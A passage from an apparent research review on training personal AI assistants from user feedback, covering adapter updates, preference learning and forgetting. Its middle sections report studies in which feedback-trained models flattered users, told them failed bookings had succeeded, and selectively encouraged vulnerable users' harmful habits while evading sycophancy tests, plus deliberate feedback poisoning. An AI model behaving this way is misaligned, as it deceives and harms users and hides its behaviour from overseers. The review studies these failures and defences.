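| SPRInG, original history | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.349 |
| SPRInG, swapped history | 0.350 | 0.352 | 0.346 |

Two periods of somebody else's texts lowered user A's score in the last period by 0.003, compared with a total gain of 0.051 over the base model. Kim and Kim conclude that SPRInG is robust to abrupt changes and to their reversal.

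The same numbers would appear if the adapter had learned little about user A in the first place. An adapter that had mainly learned to write research abstracts would perform just as well when the author changed. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart because, in every period, SPRInG trained on that period's texts before writing the test abstracts. By the first test on user B, the adapter had already trained on B's writing, and the buffer could hold B's texts. The test therefore never measured the model just after the switch, when an adapter fitted to user A's habits should hurt performance.

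The adapters probably learned more about the tasks in general than about individual users. Kim and Kim trained them directly on the general Gemma model, without the shared task training that comes first in the original OPPU, so the adapters had to learn what an abstract looks like as well as how one researcher writes. Xie and colleagues separated the two by teaching a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the tasks first. After this training, in their test on fixed histories, OPPU adapters lowered ROUGE-1 on abstracts from 0.384 to 0.355 but raised it on reviews from 0.310 to 0.328. The adapters for reviews had presumably learned something about individual users.

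The difference between the tasks makes sense, since people with more than 500 publications have presumably left many of the abstracts to their co-authors, while customers normally write their own reviews. Ana's emails are more like the reviews, so a swap test on reviews would be more informative for her than the one on abstracts.

The result of a memorisation check also fits this explanation. Kim and Kim compared the adapter's output on requests whose answers it had trained on with its output on other requests from the same user. The average ROUGE-1 score was 0.261 in both cases. They take this as evidence that the adapter does not memorise individual texts, which is good for privacy. It also means that training on a text had no visible effect on what the model wrote when given the same request again.

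A more decisive test would be to give user A an adapter trained only on user B's data, turn retrieval off, and measure the score before any further update. If the score stayed the same, the adapter would not be personal, regardless of how well SPRInG recovered.

### What a version with preference pairs would need

Every email Ana writes without an exclamation mark is weak evidence that she dislikes them. A pair of versions from before and after she deletes an exclamation mark is much more direct evidence, but SPRInG would use only the corrected version. No DPO version of SPRInG appears to have been published, but most of the parts needed to build one exist.

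The log-ratio ρ(y) measures how much more likely a text y is under the adapter than under the base model, which serves as the reference. The novelty term in SPRInG's drift score, −ρ(y)/|y|, is DPO's implicit reward with the sign reversed, averaged per token and without the factor β. For a preference pair, the natural counterpart is −[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)], which is high when the adapter does not yet separate the chosen response from the rejected one, or ranks them in the wrong order.

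Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, selected pairs in almost exactly this way. They ranked the pairs in a dataset by the difference between the two implicit rewards and kept those with the smallest difference. Training on the 10% of the data selected this way beat training on all of it in more than 67.5% of their tests, which covered four large general datasets. They selected the pairs only once, using a separate model already trained on preferences, and did not study individual users or changing preferences.

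That matters most for pairs with a negative difference, which the scoring model ranks the wrong way round. Qi, Xu and Jin regard these pairs as undesirable, although their ranking puts them first. In Ana's data, such a pair may be a mistaken click or the first sign of her change in July. SPRInG's quality term would not help to distinguish the two, because it screens out badly formed text, and both drafts are well written even when Ana clicks on the wrong one. The system would need to wait for a second, similar choice or ask her, as CORE does when it defers tentative evidence.

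The reference model also has to stay the same from month to month, or all pairs would look equally new after each reset. SPRInG's own score avoids this by always comparing the adapter with the frozen base model.

Selecting training data might help DPO less than it helps imitation training, because DPO already gives less weight to pairs the model has learned. Leaving those pairs out would save computation but change each update only a little.

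The buffer would hold pairs instead of single texts. For a new email, the system could retrieve only the versions Ana chose, or also show the model the rejected ones as examples of what to avoid. The gate and the mixing would need no changes, since they work with any adapted model. The developer would still have to watch for likelihood displacement.

Having too few pairs is a more basic obstacle. The researchers in Kim and Kim's experiments supplied at least a hundred texts per period on average, so the top 30% came to 30 or more. Ana makes one comparison a week, so 30% of a month's comparisons is only one pair. A DPO version for her would have to draw most of its pairs from her edits or wait several months between updates.

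## Whether user feedback is safe to train on

Every method that updates weights from Ana's feedback assumes that the feedback shows what she wants, and that giving her more of what she wants is good. Either assumption can fail without the other. Ana may thank the assistant for a useless draft out of politeness, and a system that trains on her thanks learns to produce something she does not want. Or she may give a thumbs up to every answer that praises her plan to open a second shop. The system then learns what she wants, but she ends up with an adviser that never warns her about the plan's risks.

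Feedback is most trustworthy when the user has to use the result. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud left in their files. For each suggestion, the system records the text on both sides of the cursor and waits until the developer moves elsewhere or changes that text. A larger model then cuts the code between the two recorded pieces to the length of one suggestion, and this becomes the training target. In live use, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Developers have a reason to correct bad code, and they can run it to see if it works. Ana has a similar reason to correct an email before she sends it, but much less reason to think hard about a thumbs up.

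Complaints also carry useful information. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to revise faulty responses with and without the user's complaint in the prompt. On real conversations, as scored by an automatic checker, the complaint raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. These figures don't measure the effect of training on complaints. The checker also tested whether each revision did what the user asked for in the complaint, which favours revisions written with the complaint in the prompt. Human annotators agreed with the checker on these conversations only a little more than expected by chance.

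### Learning from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening et al.) presents self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which turns such messages directly into weight updates. SDPO relies on the fact that a model can often improve a response when given the user's reply. It needs no preference pairs and is not a variant of DPO.

Let x be the conversation so far, y the model's response and o the user's next message. The system adds o to the prompt as a future message that should guide the answer. It then runs the same model over the original response again, without generating a new one. For each token yᵢ, it calculates

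Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)

A token that becomes less likely once the model has seen the message gets a negative value. The update is

Δθ = η × (sum over all tokens of Aᵢ × ∇ log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y))

with the values Aᵢ held fixed. In expectation, this moves the ordinary model towards the version of itself that has read the message.

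In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Aᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |
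| is | 0.98 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| wet | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The update penalises the comma most, because the model should have stopped instead of writing it. The words "water is wet" are penalised less because they follow naturally once the comma is there. The update therefore doesn't penalise "YES", but it makes the model less likely to continue after it. A thumbs down would have counted against the whole response, including the correct answer.

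Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the log-ratio for a whole response equals the user's hidden reward for it minus a normalising term. One assumption is that the model treats the user's message as evidence according to Bayes' rule, which would give the wrong result for complaints. "I said YES or NO only" is far more likely to follow a long answer than a one-word answer, so Bayes' rule would make the long answer more probable. The method works on complaints because the prompt presents the message as guidance and the model follows it, so its success depends on how well the model understands feedback.

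Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 real conversations from a collection filtered for signs of feedback, which gave about 50,000 follow-up messages. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. With 14,000 unfiltered conversations, the gains shrank to 1.4 and 0.6 points, and the score on hard maths and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The gains did not come from copying the logged responses, most of which older models had written. When they trained the smaller Qwen3-4B to imitate those responses, its AlpacaEval 2 score halved.

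The method did far better with simulated users. For one who liked concise, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, or about three updates at the batch size used. After 200 interactions it won more than 95%, which matched or beat writing the user's preferences into the prompt. The model accumulated compatible preferences, as described earlier, and quickly reversed its style when the user's preference flipped. However, in each experiment a single language model, working from a short written profile, both played the user and judged the results.

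### How much real feedback is usable

Some of the praise in real chat logs rewards bad behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that in logs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it did. Software that detects feedback also makes mistakes. GPT-4o-mini was right 55.4% of the time when it sorted user messages into praise, complaint and neither.

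Liu and colleagues then trained small models on this feedback. Training Vicuna-7B with KTO on praise and complaints from the Arena logs left its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, unchanged at 6.09 out of 10, but lowered its score on WildBench, which has longer and harder questions, from 26.0 to 21.3. They also had GPT-4o-mini write better answers to prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints. In one test, Mistral-7B scored 31.8 on WildBench when trained on answers written using the complaint, and 51.7 when trained on answers written without it. On MT-Bench, the answers written using the complaint led to the higher score, 6.3 against 5.8. One explanation they offer is that complaints often add wishes that were not in the prompt, so the model learns to depart from clear instructions.

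Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, try to separate such wishes from real errors. Their system, SLIFT, splits each message into parts and compares each part with the original task. Suppose Ana asks for an email confirming a library's order of 12 copies, and then replies: "It's 12, not 10. Make it more formal. And what's their phone number?" The three parts get different labels:

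- The number is a Fix, because every valid response to the task must get it right.
- Formality is a Spec, because some valid responses are formal and others are not.
- The phone number is Null, because it says nothing about how the email should have been written.

Li and colleagues train two LoRA adapters. The first changes the default behaviour by learning from Fixes through self-distillation, with a penalty for departing from the original model. The second learns from Specs. It reads the request and the first adapter's draft, and either keeps the draft or gives instructions for revising it. Null parts have no effect.

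On MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. SDPO on whole messages raised it to 49.6, and DPO, with pairs built from the same logs, lowered it to 47.8. Learning when to leave a draft alone was important. When Li and colleagues trained another model's second adapter only on cases that needed a revision, the model's IFEval score dropped from 69.7% to 57.6%.

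The gains from real feedback were smaller. On held-out requests from real users, SLIFT raised that model's win rate over the logged responses by only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues found fully usable feedback in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones, and the gap barely changed when they matched the two sets by type of task. Experiments with simulated users can therefore make learning from feedback look much easier than it is.

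SLIFT would also need changing before it could serve Ana. All users share its adapters, and the second adapter gets no information about who is asking. In the real logs, about 43% of the parts were Specs, which include the tastes a personal assistant most needs to learn. A version for Ana would have to put her Specs in her own adapter and also determine whether "more formal" applies to all her emails or only to those for libraries.

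### When politeness counts as success

A few wrong training examples can ruin a model that updates every night. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, ran 127 simulated "lives" of small models, some lasting a year. In most of them, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a LoRA adapter attempted 30 tasks a day in a simulated online shop. Each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. If the judge could not see the true outcome, the model could retry rejected attempts, and each successful retry also gave a preference pair for DPO. A fixed exam measured how well the model's purchases matched new requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. Models that never trained scored about 14.

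| Judge | Average score on day 14 | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 63.2 | 61 after a year |
| The model itself | 27.0 | – |
| The model itself, with the user's comments | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| Separate reader of user reactions, second version | 22.5 | – |
| Separate reader of user reactions, third version | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |

The year-long results come from separate runs. Models that judged themselves learned quickly and then declined. By day 7 they were at 55 without the user's comments and 45 with them, and adapters designed to protect earlier learning did not stop the decline. COPE also trains on scores the model predicts for itself, so it may decline similarly in long use, although it separately checks that each response completes the task.

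The separate reader was a second small model that received only the request and the user's reaction. Its second version counted warm thanks as approval. In three of five lives, the first night's training used one to three failed attempts that the user had politely given up on. The trained model's score fell to 3 or below the next day and did not recover. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. Four of its five lives scored between 53 and 60 on day 14 but declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of the attempts they trained on were failures. They trained on only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the true outcome. Kongsilp does not know whether that scarcity caused the decline.

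Across 97 two-week lives, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Part of this correlation is circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures. The first night is better evidence, since all the lives start at about the same level. Of 20 lives with a separate reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of them ended at 3 or below.

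Ana's assistant would probably be less fragile than these small models. They mainly learned to finish a purchase. They did so on 19% of exam tasks at the start and on 99% after two weeks of being judged by the true outcome. A large model that already writes good emails doesn't need to learn such a basic skill, and one bad lesson among many would do it less harm.

Another of Kongsilp's results is more worrying for Ana. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had made the right changes to their bookings, so they sincerely thanked it even after failures. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the lessons were still failures. The exam score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days. Ana can see whether an email is formal, but not whether the assistant gave a library the right delivery date, so her approval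 is good evidence of formality but almost no evidence that the date is right.

### When users reward flattery and deception

Training on user feedback can produce a harmful assistant even when the feedback accurately reflects what users like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct over repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreed with extreme political opinions. When a booking tool failed, the model told users that their booking had succeeded, because admitting the error earned a thumbs down.

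Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations easy to exploit. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, did not reveal the change. Reading the model's written reasoning might not have revealed it either, because the reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

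Williams and colleagues simulated these users and wrote the rules that made them reward bad answers. The experiments show what training does if some people give such feedback, but not how many people do. Williams and colleagues expect a separate adapter for each user to make the problem worse. A shared model has to learn which users reward flattery, whereas an adapter for one of those users would train almost entirely on feedback that rewards it.

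OpenAI had a related problem with real users a few months later. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal, alongside changes to memory and training data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model did well in automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it on 28 April. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The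 episode shows that users' immediate approval can fail to reveal sycophancy. OpenAI has not published a test that isolates the effect of the thumbs data, so we can't tell from this episode how much harm that data did by itself.

Later work suggests that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded the responses in three large sets of human comparisons by how far they agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where people judge answers to their own questions, they preferred the more agreeable response in 28.4% of cases and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. In a dataset designed to represent people from five countries, the two figures were almost equal. Much of the preference for agreement was also legitimate, because the user was right. But when Arena users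 made a moral claim that the grader considered invalid, they still favoured the more agreeable response, by 23.4 percentage points.

Training can turn a weak preference among users into a strong tendency in the model. Excluding ties, Arena users chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time. If pairs of responses differed only in agreeableness and DPO reached its optimum, the margin would be log(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. With β = 0.1, the difference in log-ratios would be 3.6, so training would multiply the odds of the agreeable response over the other by about 37. With β = 1, the factor would be only 1.4. A developer who trains on such votes with a weak penalty (a small β) should therefore expect more flattery than the votes would justify.

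Preferences stored as text can also encourage agreement, as PersistBench showed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user's profile directly before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Conversations with a different user also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links stored profiles to more agreement, but not in every model. *OP-Bench* tests for several failures, including confirming a memory that the user has made up.

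### Poisoned feedback and narrower views

Some people give misleading feedback on purpose. A user can praise unsafe answers until the assistant produces them readily, and SDPO cannot distinguish this feedback from honest feedback, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge. Separate adapters mostly confine the damage to the attacker's own assistant, but shared weights can spread it to other people. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered only by a certain cue. Here the cue would be a particular user's profile, so tests with ordinary profiles would miss it. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety behaviour unintentionally.

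Training on approval can also narrow what the user sees. If Ana prefers reviews that share her view of a novelist, the assistant will write fewer that disagree, and she will have fewer chances to choose one. Training can narrow a model's skills too. In Kongsilp's customer-service test, about three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, because the models succeeded at those most often. After 30 days of training on true outcomes, the larger model's score rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which it never practised. This is weak evidence, from only three runs, but it shows that accurate feedback can still be spread unevenly across tasks.

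### What the defences achieve

Filtering is the most obvious defence, but excluding more bad lessons can mean losing good ones. Kongsilp's third reader misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for the second. But it also identified only 59% of simple acceptances, down from 70%, which is one reason it produced so few lessons. For Ana, a filter could ignore thanks and silence and keep her edits and explicit corrections, which are more informative.

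A filter can also check the response instead of the user's reaction. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully. This often reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. In the booking test, the model stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, which the filter did not catch. Mixing in general safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

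Separate quality checks have the opposite weakness, because they can reject good corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues picked out real cases in which only the revision written using the user's complaint had fixed the problem. A strong automatic judge preferred that revision in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. Requiring such a judge to approve every update would discard much of what makes personal feedback valuable. It would be better to limit the judge to things Ana cannot easily check, such as facts and completed actions, and leave tone to her.

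There is less evidence that user controls and resets work. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised more ways for users to adjust ChatGPT's behaviour and said it would test for sycophancy before each release, but neither statement includes data on the effect of these steps. Withdrawing the update took about 24 hours. A personal adapter is much easier to restore. Twelve monthly copies of an OPPU adapter take up about 100 MB, so Ana could return to her June assistant and keep what it had learned before then.

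People who enjoy flattery may never think of resetting their assistant. The system could instead test each new adapter on a fixed set of questions and restore the previous adapter if the score fell sharply. Such a test would have caught the collapses in Kongsilp's experiments after one night. It would be less likely to catch manipulation unless the questions resembled the user's own conversations and included some where the right answer is unwelcome.

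### A trial with real users

None of these experiments trained a separate set of weights on real people's feedback for months and then checked whether those people were better off. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, comes closest in its design. In it, 992 people asked language models for advice every day for five days. The models either had no personalisation or used memories of earlier conversations or answers to a survey. Several changes in how people interacted with the models came mainly from repeated use rather than personalisation. Without an unpersonalised group for comparison, researchers would have attributed those changes to personalisation.

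To settle the question, a trial would need to randomly assign volunteers to four versions of the same assistant: one without personalisation, one that stores preferences as text, one that trains an adapter on all feedback, and one that trains it only on edits and explicit corrections. The trial should probably last at least six months, since some of Kongsilp's models did well for two weeks before they declined. The experimenters could measure how much people edit their drafts, and let them choose blind between the personalised assistant and the original. They would also need measures that the user's approval cannot influence, such as having independent experts check facts and advice, or testing each assistant on questions about which its user holds a false belief. Asking people a month later whether they still thought the advice was good would help separate lasting benefit from momentary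 pleasure.

The trial would have to be large, because serious harm to a few people can barely change the average. If 2% of users are easy to exploit, a group of 330 contains about seven of them. If their assistants went from encouraging bad decisions 10% of the time to 90%, the group's average would rise by only 1.6 percentage points, which could easily be mistaken for chance. Groups of 2,500 would each contain about 50 such users, enough to study separately. An independent monitor should also be able to switch off any adapter that becomes dangerous.

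Training on edits and corrections would pass the test if users in that group edited the model's responses less than users whose preferences were stored as text, and if the responses contained no more factual errors or false agreement, including for the users who fared worst. If only the adapters trained on all feedback did harm, developers could keep training on edits and corrections but leave out thumbs ratings and thanks. If both kinds of adapter did harm, it would be safer to store Ana's feedback in a file that she can read and correct.

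## Whether repeated updates erase what was learned before

Even if all of Ana's feedback is accurate, weekly updates could damage her assistant, because each one changes weights that also encode what it learned earlier. Researchers call the result forgetting, a word they use for three different losses. The assistant could lose Ana's earlier preferences, such as her dislike of exclamation marks; general abilities it had before she first used it, such as arithmetic; or safety behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests.

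| Loss | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Earlier preferences | How often, and by what margin, the model still ranks held-out pairs from earlier training correctly |
| General abilities | Change in accuracy on tests unrelated to the training |
| Safety behaviour | Share of unsafe requests the model refuses, or share of its answers that a judge considers harmful |

For a sequence of tasks, researchers often report backward transfer, which is the average change in performance on earlier tasks after training on later ones. A negative value means that later training made the model worse at the earlier tasks on average. Li and colleagues measured backward transfer for LifeAlign.

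*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) defines forgetting as the loss of previously acquired knowledge during a learning update. An assistant that stops writing chatty emails after Ana switches to formal ones in July has not forgotten anything in this sense, because it has lost no knowledge of what she wants. The usual measures, including the benchmarks for COPR and LifeAlign, would still count the change as forgetting. Suppose the developer holds out 20 pairs from the spring. In 12 of them Ana chose a chatty email, and in the other eight she chose the version without exclamation marks. In December the assistant ranks eight of the 20 pairs as she did then. If those are the eight about exclamation marks, it has forgotten nothing. If they are eight of the chatty ones, it has lost the only preference in the set that she still holds. Accuracy is 40% in both cases, so a fair test has to leave out the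 pairs on which she has changed her mind.

### Two preferences, one after the other

Bhandari and colleagues tested the first kind of loss directly. They trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one preference with DPO, then continued training the same adapter on a second. Each stage was one pass through at most 9,000 pairs. They used four datasets with two preferences each, and trained on each pair of preferences in both orders.

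- HH-RLHF has separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, with different kinds of prompt.
- HelpSteer2 has ratings from which they built pairs for verbosity and coherence.
- PKU-SafeRLHF also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but many of its harmlessness pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer, which makes the signal much stronger.
- UltraFeedback supplied pairs for following instructions and for honesty, which often favour the same answers.

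After each stage they calculated the DPO margin on held-out pairs, always with the original model as the reference and β = 0.3. Accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, so an unchanged model scores 50%. The table shows what happened to the preference trained first.

| Dataset | Order of training | Margin after stage 1 | Margin after stage 2 | Accuracy after stage 1 | Accuracy after stage 2 |
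|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.73 | 0.23 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.93 | 0.71 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.05 | 3.78 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.93 | 0.72 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.62 | 1.23 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.07 | 16.93 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
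| UltraFeedback | Instructions, honesty | 8.20 | 15.11 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instructions | 5.33 | 13.11 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The worst loss was in HH-RLHF, where training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8% but did not erase it. When harmlessness came first, its margin fell by only 23.6%. That order also produced the better final model on both preferences, though with a single random seed this could be chance.

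Harmlessness training seems to have reduced helpfulness by about the same amount whether or not the model had already learned helpfulness, so the drop may not be forgetting in the usual sense. The training lowered the helpfulness margin by 0.503 in a model that had just learned helpfulness, and by 0.508 when it came first and was applied to the original model. If the reduction doesn't depend on earlier learning, protecting the weights that store helpfulness would be less useful than finding harmlessness pairs that don't also penalise helpful answers.

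In UltraFeedback, accuracy on each preference kept improving while the model trained on the other. This is unsurprising because the second stage was largely more training on the same thing. Training on instructions alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

Results on PKU-SafeRLHF suggest, but do not prove, that a strong preference survives later training. Helpfulness training raised the harmlessness margin even when it came before harmlessness training, so the two preferences are partly compatible in this dataset, and that compatibility alone could explain why harmlessness survived. The results also show that one measure is not enough, because when harmlessness training came second, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points. The margin must have risen a great deal for a minority of pairs and fallen below zero for many others.

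Bhandari and colleagues scored each pair by subtracting the rejected response's average log-probability per token from the chosen response's, without a reference model. They sorted the pairs into quarters by this difference after stage 1 and compared how it later changed. When harmlessness followed helpfulness in HH-RLHF, the difference grew for 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs. It fell by 0.093 on average in the quarter where it had been largest and did not fall in the quarter where it had been smallest. In UltraFeedback, the quarter with the largest differences gained most, by 0.81 in one order and 1.03 in the other. An assistant could therefore lose one of Ana's firmest preferences while its average score on her old pairs stayed the same.

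### Why updates at right angles can still do damage

Two preferences conflict directly if the update that helps one is the reverse of the update that helps the other. Bhandari and colleagues looked for such conflict by calculating the cosine between the gradients of the two losses during stage 2. A cosine of −1 means the gradients are exactly opposed, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average cosines ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, even in the runs where performance on the earlier preference got worse.

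An update at right angles to the old loss's gradient is guaranteed to leave that loss unchanged only if the step is very small. Someone one metre from a lamppost who walks one metre at right angles to it ends up 1.41 metres away. Similarly, hundreds of such steps can take a model far from weights that suited the old preference, and the old pairs no longer contribute a gradient that would pull it back. The gradient also came from one fixed batch of old pairs, so the update may harm other pairs more.

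The cosines may also understate the conflict. Gradients from small batches are noisy, so even two batches of pairs about the same preference might have a cosine near zero. Bhandari and colleagues don't report that comparison, and without it we can't tell whether −0.007 is negligible.

Their second check is weaker. They treated all the entries of the adapter as one long vector and found that stage 2 moved it by 4.5 to 16.1% of its length, again at right angles to its stage 1 position. However, the vector's length after stage 1 was between 48.8 and 49.4 on every dataset, and the random numbers that normally fill the matrix A before training would alone give an adapter of this shape a length of about 48.9. The comparison was therefore mostly with random starting values, and almost any update would be at right angles to those. An adapter also acts through the product BA, so a change at right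 angles to its entries can still alter its effect. If B and A were single numbers, both equal to 1, changing them to 0.5 and 1.5 would be a move at right angles to (1, 1), but it would lower their product from 1 to 0.75. Bhandari and colleagues rightly call this evidence suggestive.

### Small models trained on three tasks

A model small enough for Ana's laptop may forget earlier training more easily. Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026), in *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, trained three models of about a billion parameters on 500 examples from each of three tasks. Each model learned to classify statements by central banks, then to answer school science questions, and finally to solve arithmetic problems, using a single rank-8 LoRA adapter without replay. Each task took only about 31 updates.

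| Model | Average accuracy before training | After all three tasks | Backward transfer | Final accuracy with the order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 40.4% | 32.0% | −19.3 points | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 42.5% | 48.5% | −5.2 points | 50.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 38.0% | 59.1% | +3.0 points | 56.5% |

Trained on the same data with the same settings, Gemma ended up worse than it started and was the most affected by task order, while Qwen improved on earlier tasks as it learned later ones.

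Arithmetic training did the most damage, and it even made the models worse at arithmetic. Llama's accuracy on those problems fell from 44% to 24%. The training examples contained only final answers, so the models may have learned to skip the intermediate steps. If so, the format of the training examples caused the drop in arithmetic accuracy, rather than forgetting.

Paula and colleagues measured how far each model's next-token predictions had moved from the original model's on a fixed set of questions not used in training, but they did not test general ability directly. The KL divergence after all three tasks was 8.0 for Gemma, 3.8 for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, and arithmetic caused the largest rise in every model. Some of that rise may reflect only a change of format, because a model that starts its answer with a digit instead of a word has a very different first token. Across both task orders,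 higher divergence went with lower accuracy on the three tasks (a correlation of −0.68), but this relationship was much weaker in the reversed order (−0.29) than in the original (−0.85). A developer could use the divergence as a quick warning sign, but would still need to test the model. The tasks also did not involve any user's preferences.

Training on general data and merging model weights have both had disappointing results in larger studies as remedies for lost abilities. *CapTrack* (2026), which scores many capabilities separately, compared training on legal text with training on general instructions and preferences. The general data led to slightly larger declines in maths and reasoning, but smaller declines in some other abilities. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that merging a model's weights from before and after training did not prevent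 forgetting.

### Why on-policy training may forget less

A different approach is on-policy training, which uses responses that the model already tends to give. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task. Many policies can solve a task equally well, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original.

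Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a reward of 0 or 1 and under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training converges to the correct policy with the smallest divergence from the original model. Suppose the original model gives a wrong answer half the time, correct answer A 40% of the time and correct answer B 10% of the time. On-policy training that rewards any correct answer can remove the wrong one and keep A and B in their old proportions, which gives 80% and 20%. The divergence from the original model is then log 2, or 0.69. A model trained to imitate perfectly a fixed dataset containing only answer B would also always be right, but its divergence would be log 10, or 2.3.

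Researchers trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty) preserved other abilities much better than imitation did. A curve based on the KL divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among these models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network. In the small network, measures of how far the weights had moved explained at most 58%, even when weighted by Fisher information as in EWC.

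With the small network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate which correct labels would keep it closest to its starting point. They then trained the network to imitate those labels, and it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This suggests that forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with rather than on the training method itself.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with Llama and Qwen models. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on general-knowledge questions, imitating a larger model's answers raised accuracy by 11.1 points but lowered the average on other tests, including two safety tests, by 38.5 points. Training with GRPO raised accuracy by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the protection came mainly from the on-policy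 data.

Their most useful finding for a personal assistant is that the data need not be completely fresh. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers caused severe forgetting when all the answers came from the original model, but little or none when the model produced a new set before each pass. Monthly batches of new drafts might therefore also be fresh enough to limit forgetting.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows theoretically that, in a simplified model with one old and one new behaviour, on-policy updates barely disturb the old behaviour when the two are well separated. This result assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour. Imitating only new data moves all the probability to the new behaviour, but developers can prevent this by mixing in old examples.

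### Challenges to the KL explanation

Later results give stronger support to the claim that on-policy data reduces forgetting than to the claim that KL divergence generally predicts it. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six results for each combination of model and dataset.

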